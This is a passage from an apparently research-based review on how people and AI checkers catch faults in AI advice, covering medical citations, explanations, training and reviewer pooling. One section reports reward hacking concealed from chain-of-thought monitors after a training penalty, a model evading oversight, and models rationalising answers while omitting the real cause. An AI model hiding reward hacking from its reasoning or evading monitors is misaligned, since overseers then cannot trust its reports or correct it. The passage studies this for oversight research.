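| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept her own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

When a citation seemed to support the AI's answer, physicians abandoned a right answer in 15 of 23 cases (65%), not much less often than they corrected a wrong one (77%). In those 15 cases, they had already worked out the question themselves and had a valid reason to keep their first answer.

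### What the CORA study cannot show

Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which answers seemed to have support, so the gap between 23 of 25 and 8 of 23 doesn't show that citations caused physicians to give up right answers. The two groups of questions may have differed. When two diagnoses are hard to tell apart, a passage about one may seem to fit the other. The physician may also be less sure of her first answer, so she might have switched even without a citation.

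Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so an existing inclination to switch may also have led them to rate the passages more favorably. The study therefore can't show how many of the 15 physicians' right answers would have stayed the same if CORA had given no sources. The numbers are also small, with 95% confidence intervals of 79% to 100% for keeping a right answer without apparent support and 17% to 53% with it.

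It's also unclear what caused the overall gain in accuracy, because no group saw CORA's answers without citations and no group simply looked at the questions a second time. Reconsidering a question can lead physicians to correct a wrong answer or abandon a right one. In six of the 23 harmful changes, CORA had agreed with the physician's original correct answer, so deference to the AI can't explain those six.

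Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment in which both right and wrong answers would come with supporting sources, contradicting sources, sources that only match the topic, or no sources. Assigning these at random would let researchers measure the effect of the citation separately from the difficulty of the question. Experiments with non-experts suggest that citations have some effect regardless of their content. In one that Chanda and colleagues cite, people reported more trust in an AI's answers when the answers included citations, even randomly chosen ones. However, reported trust is weaker evidence of an effect than a changed decision.

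The study may also overstate how much checking happens in practice. Physicians had to rate every passage before they could continue, while a clinician between appointments may never open the link. The relevant sentences were highlighted, which made the passages quicker to read. On the other hand, the researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbook, so physicians could not judge a source by its reputation.

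Chanda and colleagues attribute the failure to the display, which made wrong answers look well supported, rather than to physicians' judgement of the citations. That is hard to reconcile with their own question, which asked whether each passage contained enough information to support the answer. If the answer was wrong and the source was right, a physician who chose "supports" misjudged the passage. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because a better display can remove misleading passages, but a physician who can't tell a relevant passage from a conclusive one will still need help with the rest.

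### Highlighted regions of an image

An image classifier can highlight the parts of a scan that most influenced its prediction. This shows a radiologist where the evidence may be, but she still has to decide what she sees there, such as whether a highlighted shadow on the lung is a tumour.

Highlighting the parts of an image that a model relied on can expose some faults quickly. Fok and Weld give the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. A radiologist who sees that mark highlighted can dismiss the model's reasoning at a glance, but she must still read the scan, because the patient may have cancer anyway. When the model highlights a plausible region for a wrong diagnosis, the highlight may only make the error more convincing.

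A randomised trial by Jabbour and colleagues in 2023 tested whether visual explanations protect clinicians against a systematically biased AI when they diagnose patients from short written cases. According to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, the biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the harm. Such explanations ought to be well suited to exposing systematic bias, since they can show that a model relies on the wrong feature, but clinicians would still have to recognise the feature as wrong and change their decision.

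Explanations have also added little when the AI was generally helpful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when the display also highlighted the regions that led to the prediction. The last increase was not statistically significant. Everyone went through the three conditions in the same order, so any improvement could have come from looking at the scans again. The averages also combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they could hide a benefit in one group and harm in the other.

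Much of the research on medical images measures how people feel about explanations. In one of the stronger studies in the review, 118 participants preferred explanations that showed how an image would have to change for the AI to reach a different conclusion. Participants who saw these explanations understood them better and trusted the AI more than those who saw two kinds of highlighting. But the participants were not medical experts, and greater trust is useful only if it makes people accept more right advice than wrong advice.

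### Reading the model's reasoning

Language models can write out a series of steps, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Readers can check some of these steps. If a model multiplies a child's weight by a dose per kilogram, a nurse can look up the weight in the chart and redo the multiplication. It is much harder for her to check a claim that the symptoms fit a stomach bug, because she would need to diagnose the child herself.

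*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested several forms of written explanation, randomly assigning 25 people to each. Participants had a stake in correctly judging whether an AI's answers were right. The experiment measured "false trust", the share of wrong answers among those a person judged correct.

| Explanation shown | Answers people judged correct | False trust |
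|---|---|---|
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 58.5% | 43.6% |
| The model's full reasoning | 64.5% | 41.9% |

People who saw the full reasoning therefore accepted wrong answers in about 27% of all their judgements (0.645 × 0.419). The experiment found that reasoning and explanations written after the answer persuaded people that more of the answers were correct. False trust depends on the share of answers that are wrong, so it is not a miss rate. If half of the answers had been wrong, people would have missed 54% of the faults. If fewer had been wrong, the same 27% would mean a higher miss rate.

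Written explanations can persuade physicians too. Bokov and colleagues cite a study by Umerenkov and colleagues (2023) in which explanations from a language model made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

### Why the written reasons can omit the real one

A language model's written reasoning is part of its output. Training rewards reasoning that leads to good answers or earns good ratings, but does not guarantee that it mentions everything that influenced the answer. Bokov and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that models can rationalise an answer after the fact while leaving out the information that determined it.

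A model's answer may not depend on the written steps, even when they are correct. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers gave small language models correct worked solutions to school maths problems but replaced the final line with a wrong answer. One model repeated the wrong answer in 63% of 500 trials and gave the right one in 28%. Another, Phi-3-mini, repeated the wrong answer in 47% of 200 trials and was never right. The solutions were supplied to the models, so the experiment doesn't show how they use their own reasoning. It does cast doubt on tests of reasoning in which researchers corrupt a written solution and check whether the answer changes, because the model may just be copying the last line.

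An answer can also be right when the written reasoning is invalid. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used maths problems for which a program could check every written step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid reasoning. In another test, the researchers shuffled a tenth of the word fragments in some sentences of the training examples. Models trained on this text were almost as accurate as before, but none of the reasoning they wrote passed the check. The researchers caution that invalid written steps do not prove the model did no useful reasoning internally.

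Given those results, an overseer who checked carefully and rejected every answer with a broken step would wrongly reject nearly a third of the right answers to the hardest problems. If she ignored broken steps because the answer is often right anyway, reading the reasoning would give her little protection against wrong answers.

Training can make omissions from a model's written reasoning more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. These shortcuts, called reward hacking, earn a high score without doing the task as intended. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking increased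 by 26% over the run, while words about hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty on the text caused the decline in mentions. Google says this is why it does not normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The run was small and did not produce a released model, so 36.4% is not an estimate for Gemini 4 Argon. Even at the start, the reasoning omitted 11.2% of hacks, so it would have been an incomplete record without the penalty too.

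Researchers disagree about how far to generalise from such failures. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that their team at Google DeepMind helped move the field away from the belief that chain of thought is often unfaithful. Written reasoning should be most informative when the model can't solve a problem without writing down intermediate results. That advantage may be shrinking. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's Astra, the model can do much more without written reasoning than its predecessor and has more control over what it writes. TNW (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning was also harder to monitor when the model tried to evade oversight.

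Most faults in medical or air traffic advice do not involve a model trying to evade anyone. If an overseer only needs to decide whether one answer is right, Fok and Weld's argument still holds, because even an unfaithful explanation is good enough if it helps her verify the answer. But an unfaithful explanation can mislead her when she needs to diagnose the fault. If a language model explained an invented splint as usual for wrist injuries, a physician could still check the order list and delete it. But if the splint really came from another patient's chart, the explanation would steer her away from the cause.

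### A fluent account of corrupted data

A language model can also explain what another system is doing. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tested this in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, using software that estimates demand on the German electricity grid and adjusts generation. At every step, a language model received the latest reading and the software's estimates and action, then wrote one sentence explaining the action. The study used GPT-4o, Claude-3-Opus and a Gemini model, and the first two are now well behind current systems.

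For ten steps, they added 600 megawatts to the true demand reading, and the software's estimate drifted by as much as 490 megawatts. None of the 30 explanations questioned the reading or recommended checking it. At the last corrupted step, GPT-4o described the increase in generation as a routine response to a small rise in demand. Its explanation accurately repeated the numbers it had received, so an operator checking it against the same data would have found no discrepancy.

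This is weak evidence about the models' general ability to notice bad data. The software's estimate was normally off by about 403 megawatts, and the corruption was only modestly larger than that. Raval and colleagues tested one size of error and did not check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught it. The language models saw one step at a time and had no second source for demand, so they had little to compare the reading with.

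In another test, the software raised generation when demand was about to fall, or lowered it when demand was about to rise, even though its own planning method rated an action in the opposite direction as better. The language models justified 51 of 60 such actions (85%), describing them as saving money, smoothing demand or following the forecast. The prompt had asked why the software chose the action, and had told the model to focus on practical effects and leave out the maths. Asking whether the action made sense might have produced more objections. Each change was also tiny compared with the size of the grid, so the experiment tested only whether models excuse poor choices that pose little danger.

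Raval and colleagues showed that the explanations were misleading, but they tested no human operators, so the study does not show how many people would have believed the explanations. An operator who knows the usual pattern of demand might notice an odd reading anyway, or might relax because the explanation describes it as routine.

### Including the case against an answer

Asking the AI for objections as well as reasons may be safer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, people who saw arguments both for and against the AI's answer had the lowest rate of false trust. Like Fok and Weld's suggestion for the maze with three exits, this gives the reader material for comparing the alternatives. Raval and colleagues propose making the explainer compare the chosen action with the next-best one, but they have not tested this.

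For citations, Chanda and colleagues suggest telling the reader when the search found only weak evidence, and whether a source establishes the answer or is only about the same topic. Both could help a physician spend less time on the passages least likely to settle her question. But if the same model assesses the sources, a misunderstanding that led it to a wrong answer may also make its assessment wrong.

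Arguments against an answer have a similar weakness when they rely on the same data as the answer. In the energy-grid experiment, a model asked to argue against raising generation would still have used a demand reading that was 600 megawatts too high. Raval and colleagues also propose giving the model an independent demand estimate from the grid operator and asking it to report any disagreement between the two figures. The person overseeing the system could also see the disagreement if her display showed both.

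## Can training and working procedures improve detection?

People who have seen an advisory system fail are more likely to catch its next fault, at least if it fails in the same way. Warnings and courses on AI seem to help less. Some changes in working procedure also reduce missed faults, but partly by making people more willing to object, so they also reject more correct advice.

### Practising with failures

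Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and diagnosed the cause. Students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs, which each appeared for 10 seconds. They had two smaller tasks to do at the same time.

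The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, about half the students also experienced two breakdowns for which the aid raised no alarm, and the experimenter gave them feedback on how well they had detected the breakdowns. In the main session, the aid raised no alarm for two of the 14 breakdowns and misdiagnosed the final breakdown.

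| | Only warned | Warned and practised with missing alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first breakdown without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second breakdown without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | About three quarters | About three quarters |

Practice made a large difference at the first missing alarm, although each percentage comes from only about ten people. By the second, students who had only heard the warning did almost as well, so they apparently learned from one failure on the job what the others had learned in training. But neither experience made people more suspicious of the aid's diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues recount the reverse pattern in an earlier experiment by the same research group, where practice with wrong diagnoses led people to check diagnoses more thoroughly, but not to check the system more often when the aid was silent. By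 analogy, a clinician who has practised finding invented statements in drafted notes may be no better at finding omissions.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested practice with wrong diagnoses on 88 students, again after warning everyone. The aid's first diagnosis was wrong for half of the students. Everyone then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Of the 44 students who had experienced the early failure, 2 (5%) accepted the final, wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 (20%) of the 44 who had not. The difference is just significant by Fisher's exact test (p = 0.049). Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, describe the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

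Neither Bahner and colleagues nor Reichenbach and colleagues report how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so it is unclear whether students who had experienced the aid failing became better at judging it or just quicker to disagree with it.

### Looking without seeing

Students who experienced the early failure opened 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others. That gap seems too small to explain a fourfold difference in missed faults, and opening a reading was a poor indicator that a student had absorbed it.

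Of the 11 students who accepted the last wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that contradicted it. When the researchers stopped the simulation at that point and asked what the readings had shown, four of these five could not answer correctly. Three of them reported a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, but the flow was much lower. Only four of the 77 students who caught the fault failed to recall what they had checked.

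In another experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 11 of the 18 people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings. People who caught the fault spent longer on each reading. A hospital that logs whether clinicians open the patient's chart would therefore record many missed faults as properly checked.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. In the Berlin experiments, practice reduced the number of missed faults but did not eliminate them, which is compatible with this claim if "prevent" means "eliminate".

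Practice also has an advantage over ordinary experience because a trainer can point out the failure. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to decide whether to give a fictitious treatment to patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to it. The physicians trusted the classification and did not use the available evidence to override it. In one experiment, they did not notice that the treatment never worked.

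### Teaching people about AI

Many organisations offer staff a general course on AI instead of practice with a particular system's failures. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

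| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the errors affected only the other three, physicians' reasoning scores fell by about 28 points in those cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the advice, though they were free to ignore it.

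The trial shows that a 20-hour course is not enough to protect physicians from faulty advice, but it can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. The trial probably also overstates how much the errors misled physicians. The comparison group had correct advice on the same cases, so a physician who rejected the faulty advice and worked alone would still have been at a disadvantage.

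A shorter lesson had similarly limited results. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They seem to have known that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether it had made their answers more accurate. All the students heard the lecture, so this study doesn't measure the effect of teaching either.

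### Accuracy reminders and traffic lights

The group in Pakistan then tried to focus physicians' suspicion on the cases where the advice was wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians with AI training to diagnose six cases with or without two additions to the display. ChatGPT-5.1 supplied the recommendations, and those for three of the six cases contained deliberate errors.

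The two additions were a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured signal for each recommendation. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's record of the trial, three language models each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour. Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was above this but below 100%, and green that it was 100%.

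Physicians with the additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score averages over cases with right and wrong advice, so the gain could have come from fewer missed faults, fewer false rejections or both. The trial also can't separate the effects of the two additions. The colours seem the more likely cause, because half of the recommendations were faulty and a reminder of high accuracy on standard tests would have understated that risk.

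The signals may work less well on a model's own mistakes. The researchers inserted the tested errors into the advice, so the models rating it, including GPT-5.1 itself, had no particular reason to make the same errors.

### Test cases in the work stream

An employer can use hidden test cases with known answers as a basis for paying overseers to check advice, and to measure missed faults and false rejections. If an overseer gets feedback on these cases, they also affect how common she thinks faults are.

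*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run as contests on DiagnosUs, an app where people label medical images for prize money. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were blasts, which in this task meant cancerous. A third of the images were test cases, and participants learned the right answer after each one. The researchers set the share of blasts among the test cases at 20% for some participants and 50% for others. Participants got no feedback on the other images, of which 20% were blasts in every group. Some participants answered yes or no, and others gave a probability.

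When 20% of the test cases were blasts, participants missed about 35% to 40% of the blasts among the ordinary images and raised false alarms on about 10% to 15% of the healthy cells. When half of the test cases were blasts, participants missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer. Blasts were equally common among the ordinary images in both conditions, so their true prevalence can't explain the change.

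This looks like a looser criterion. Suppose someone starts with a miss rate of 37.5% and a false alarm rate of 12.5%, the midpoints of those ranges. Under the simplest assumptions of signal detection theory, she could bring both rates to 23% by loosening her criterion, with no change in sensitivity. Among 1,000 cells with 200 blasts, she would miss 46 instead of 75 but raise 185 false alarms instead of 100. If she reviewed 10,000 pieces of advice with a fault rate of 1%, the same shift would lead her to catch 14 more of the 100 faults but wrongly reject about 1,050 more pieces of sound advice. Frequent test faults are therefore worth considering only where a missed fault does far more harm than a needless objection.

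Participants may have changed their criterion deliberately. Only the test cases counted towards the prizes, so a person who saw many blasts among them had good reason to say "yes" more often. The test cases also raised the share of blasts among all the images from 20% to 30%, so feedback may not be the only cause of the change. The participants labelled images without AI advice, so the size of the effect may differ for people who see a recommendation first.

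Epping and colleagues recommend using separate sets of test cases for measurement and feedback. In the measurement set, positive cases should be as common as in real work, so that the results reflect normal performance. If people are missing too many positive cases, the organisation can include a higher share of them in the feedback set.

### When several reviewers share a bias

Asking several people to review each case and taking a majority vote usually reduces errors, but it can increase them if most reviewers miss the fault. If each of three reviewers is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability:

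p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This is higher than p when p is above 50% and lower when p is below 50%.

| Each reviewer misses | Majority of three misses | Majority of seven misses |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of faults | 10% | 3% |
| 40% of faults | 35% | 29% |
| 60% of faults | 65% | 71% |

Epping and colleagues found such a reversal when they reanalysed an earlier experiment with students. When only 10% of cells were blasts, students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average, and the miss rate rose as the researchers pooled more judgements.

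The table is also too optimistic, because reviewers who do the same work under the same conditions tend to make the same mistakes. If seven reviewers have learned that faults are rare, they may all want strong evidence before objecting. A draft that looks only slightly odd will then get past all seven, and their agreement will make it look safe.

The organisation could instead reject advice if any reviewer objects. Suppose three independent reviewers each miss 40% of faults and reject 10% of correct advice. Together they would miss only 6% of faults but reject 27% of correct advice. If they shared a bias, they would catch fewer faults.

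Another solution is to ask reviewers how likely a fault is, average their answers, and correct the average for their shared bias. Epping and colleagues did this with the formula:

ln[f/(1 − f)] = α ln[p/(1 − p)] + β

Here p is the average judgement and f is the corrected one. Test cases with known answers determine α and β. For example, if both are 1, the formula turns an average of 35% into 59%, so a case that reviewers thought was probably harmless is now rated as probably a fault.

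In one set of pooled judgements from the contests, about three quarters of the images with averages between 29% and 43% were blasts. After correction, groups of nine missed about 9% of blasts and gave false alarms on only about 3% of healthy cells. Groups that voted yes or no missed 28% of blasts. Correcting individuals' judgements without then correcting the group's raised the individual miss rate to about 60%. The method needs nine judgements per case and a supply of test cases, which few hospitals could provide for every drafted message.

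### Judging before or after seeing the advice

An overseer who forms her own judgement before seeing the machine's advice has something to compare it with, which should also help her notice omissions. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before making their own judgement.

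*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 US physicians using a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, using ordinary medical references, then gave the AI their answers and could revise them after seeing its analysis. In both groups, the AI could also summarise where it and the physician agreed and disagreed.

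| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% (75% before seeing the AI's analysis) |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses | 3% of sampled cases | 48% of sampled cases |

The difference in overall scores was not significant (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of physician first to 7.6 in favour of AI first). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9% higher (p = 0.026). But the AI alone averaged 87%, so deferring to it was usually a good strategy. The trial did not compare the two orders separately on cases where the AI was wrong, so it does not show which order catches more faults.

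The last row of the table shows a problem with the physician-first procedure. The AI received the physician's answers before giving its own analysis, and they sometimes influenced it despite instructions to disregard them. If the AI repeats an overseer's diagnosis, she may mistake this for independent confirmation. The software should therefore produce its analysis before it receives her diagnosis, and show her the analysis only after she has answered.

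Recording people's answers before they see the AI's advice makes it possible to count how often their answers improve or worsen afterward. After physicians saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Answering first does not guarantee that people will keep a right answer. The physicians in the dermatology experiment also answered first, but they gave up 17 of their 48 right answers when the AI was wrong.

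### Forced reflection and time pressure

Requiring people to answer before they see the advice is one example of cognitive forcing, which makes them think before they can accept a recommendation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work on cognitive forcing by Buçinca and colleagues (2021). It distinguishes this approach to over-reliance, which encourages people to consider the evidence themselves, from methods that try to teach them how reliable the system is.

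*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that earlier interventions reduced over-reliance, including one that made people choose between seeing the AI's suggestion and seeing its confidence. However, people can reduce how much wrong advice they accept just by accepting less advice overall.

A compulsory step can also become a habit. Manzey's students opened the readings as instructed, but some didn't absorb what the readings showed. It might help to make the overseer record what the evidence shows before she can accept the advice, for example by typing in the nitrogen flow instead of ticking a box to confirm that she checked it. This would target those students' failure, but their results don't show that it would work.

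People check an aid's advice less when accepting it lets them finish sooner. In one of the spacecraft experiments, some students had an aid that would carry out the whole repair once they confirmed its diagnosis. They accepted diagnoses faster and skipped more of the laborious checks than students who had to do the repair themselves. Manzey and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), in which the aid waited for a fixed period and then acted unless someone vetoed it. People gained nothing by hurrying, and they spent more time cross-checking than people with a less automated aid. The groups also differed in time pressure and practice, so the waiting period may not be the cause.

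When time is short, it may be safer for an automated aid to describe the problem than to recommend a response. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) with pilots whose aircraft were icing up. Accurate aids helped, but pilots did worse with inaccurate aids than with none. They often followed the inaccurate advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action than when it only indicated where the ice was.

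The trials with physicians allowed much more time. Qazi's participants had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. A procedure that depends on careful thought may be less helpful to a clinician who has one minute to approve a message.

### What these measures cost

Few of the experiments measured missed faults and false rejections separately, so the cost in rejected good advice is often unknown.

| Measure | Intended effect | Missed faults | False rejections |
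|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with wrong diagnoses | Closer checking | 5%, against 20% without practice | Unknown |
| Reminder and coloured signals | Suspicion of the right cases | Unknown; overall score rose 7.6 points | Unknown |
| Feedback with more positive cases | Looser criterion | Fewer | More |
| Judging before seeing the advice | Less deference | Unknown | Unknown |

More frequent objections do not necessarily mean that people are detecting faults better. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI's advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was correct in about two thirds of those cases. More detailed displays changed how often participants followed the advice, but not how well they distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice.

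A procedure that improves detection can still take more time than it saves. In Everett's trial, judging first took 57 seconds longer per case, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and significant. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that catching a fault saves 590 minutes. An extra 57 seconds on each of 1,000 cases adds up to 950 minutes, so the procedure would have to catch at least 1.6 more faults to save as much time as it takes. At a fault rate of 1%, that means raising the share of faults caught by 16 percentage points. At 0.1%, there is only one fault to catch, so the procedure could save at most 590 minutes, less than the 950 it takes.

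The benefits may also fade. In the spacecraft simulation, trust largely recovered over the 20 correct diagnoses that followed the early failure, while participants kept doing the extra checking. But those diagnoses took only about two hours, and Manzey and colleagues point out that in real work such effects develop over months and years.

Employers could renew overseers' experience of faults by planting some in the drafts they review. An overseer who reviews 50 drafts a day with a fault rate of 0.1% will encounter a real fault about once every 20 working days. If her employer plants faults in another 2% of drafts, she will encounter about one planted fault a day. If each takes ten minutes to repair, this would use about 2% of an eight-hour day. The planted faults would need to include omissions and bad data as well as invented statements, because practice with one kind of failure did not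 carry over to another in Bahner's experiment.

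## Can a second AI find what people miss?

An organisation can also have a second AI model check the advice before a person sees it. The checker reads every draft and flags those that seem wrong, so the overseer can spend her time on them. It can read ten thousand drafts without tiring. But it adds protection only if it finds faults that she would miss, and if she still judges for herself after seeing its results.

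### When two checkers miss the same faults

Suppose the checker and the person each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If the same faults defeat both of them, they still miss 20% together, and the second check has achieved nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between, where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses:

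Share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

| Correlation (ρ) | Both miss 20% | One misses 20%, the other 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 2% |
| 0.26 | 8.2% | 5.1% |
| 0.36 | 9.8% | 6.3% |
| Highest possible | 20% | 10% |

The two middle rows use correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured among 15 language models judging true and false claims. They used a simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. The correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the table, switching to a checker from another family cuts the joint misses from 9.8% to 8.2%, while halving the checker's own miss rate cuts them to 6.3%. The measured benefit of mixing families was smaller than the table's. Both models accepted 8.9% of false claims in mixed pairs, compared with 9.8% in same-family pairs, and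 with another kind of classifier the mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The checker's accuracy therefore matters more to a buyer than who made it.

Adding more checkers doesn't help much either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. "Wrong" meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, so some shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. The problem may also grow as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models overlap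 more in their mistakes.

### Omissions

People have trouble noticing what a text leaves out, so an overseer would most like a machine to catch omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether a language model could do this with clinical notes like those AI scribes draft from recorded consultations. They made copies of complete notes, each with one error. In 293 copies they removed a fact that the consultation had established, and in 202 they added or altered something. A language model then read the transcript and the note and judged the note.

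Across eight versions, the judge scored the faulty note below the correct copy of the same note 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, counting ties as half. For omissions, the range was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. In ordinary use, there is no correct copy to compare with. The version that caught the most omissions flagged 42% of notes with an omission, but also 32% of complete notes.

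Fox and colleagues tried five kinds of remedy: telling the judge to look for missing information, replacing its yes-or-no verdict with a score, asking it eight times, rewording its instructions, and having a program optimise the wording. These mostly changed how readily the judge objected, and none made it usable on single notes. Fox and colleagues suggest that a model asked "is anything missing?" has no text to check.

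It worked better to change the task so that a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. This caught 37% of omissions and flagged 6% of complete notes. A more elaborate version caught 25% and flagged 3%. Both versions failed when the note still mentioned the missing fact elsewhere, such as under another heading.

The judges in the main test had to answer without reasoning first, to keep costs realistic, so these results may understate what a more expensive checker can do. One version using a Gemini model caught about 20% of omissions with fewer than 4% false alarms.

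Even a weak checker can help an overseer decide where to look. Suppose 1% of 10,000 notes have an important omission. The 37% version would flag about 650 notes, 37 of them faulty. With the costs in Lijo's earlier example, the overseer should spend nine and a half minutes on each flagged note and skip the rest. She would spend less time overall, and about 69 faults would get through instead of 85, though 63 of the 69 would be in notes that nobody opened.

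Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. That was a different task, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it would make sense to have the checker look for invented content and to ask the person what the note should contain.

### Errors that announce themselves

AI agents, which act by calling software tools, have a similar weakness. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) reports 1,920 trials in which six models did simulated tasks such as trading and booking travel. In most trials, one of the tools failed once. Three of the four kinds of failure produced an error message. In the fourth, the tool returned a plausible but wrong result, such as a number off by 20% to 60%.

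| What the tool did | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|
| Returned an error message | 91.3% |
| Returned a wrong value silently | 58.8% |
| Worked correctly | 26.8% |

If we allow for the false alarms in the last row and use the simplest assumptions of signal detection theory, a silent fault looked only about 0.8 standard deviations more suspicious than a correct result, while an error message looked 2.0 standard deviations more suspicious. Telling the agents to check every result made no difference in the one pair of models Kraishan tried it on. Models that reason at length before acting detected a smaller share of faults than their simpler counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points.

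These were not the strongest models available, and an agent that noticed a fault but did not mention it counted as missing it. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a general-purpose agent will catch bad data. A lagging aircraft position, for example, is a silent fault unless software compares it with the radar.

### What the checker believes about the adviser

An AI reviewer may also check less if someone tells it that the adviser is reliable. Lijo had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 review AI-drafted briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. The reviewer could look up any figure. Its instructions set the time lost at 3 minutes per look-up and 10 hours per uncaught error, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error.

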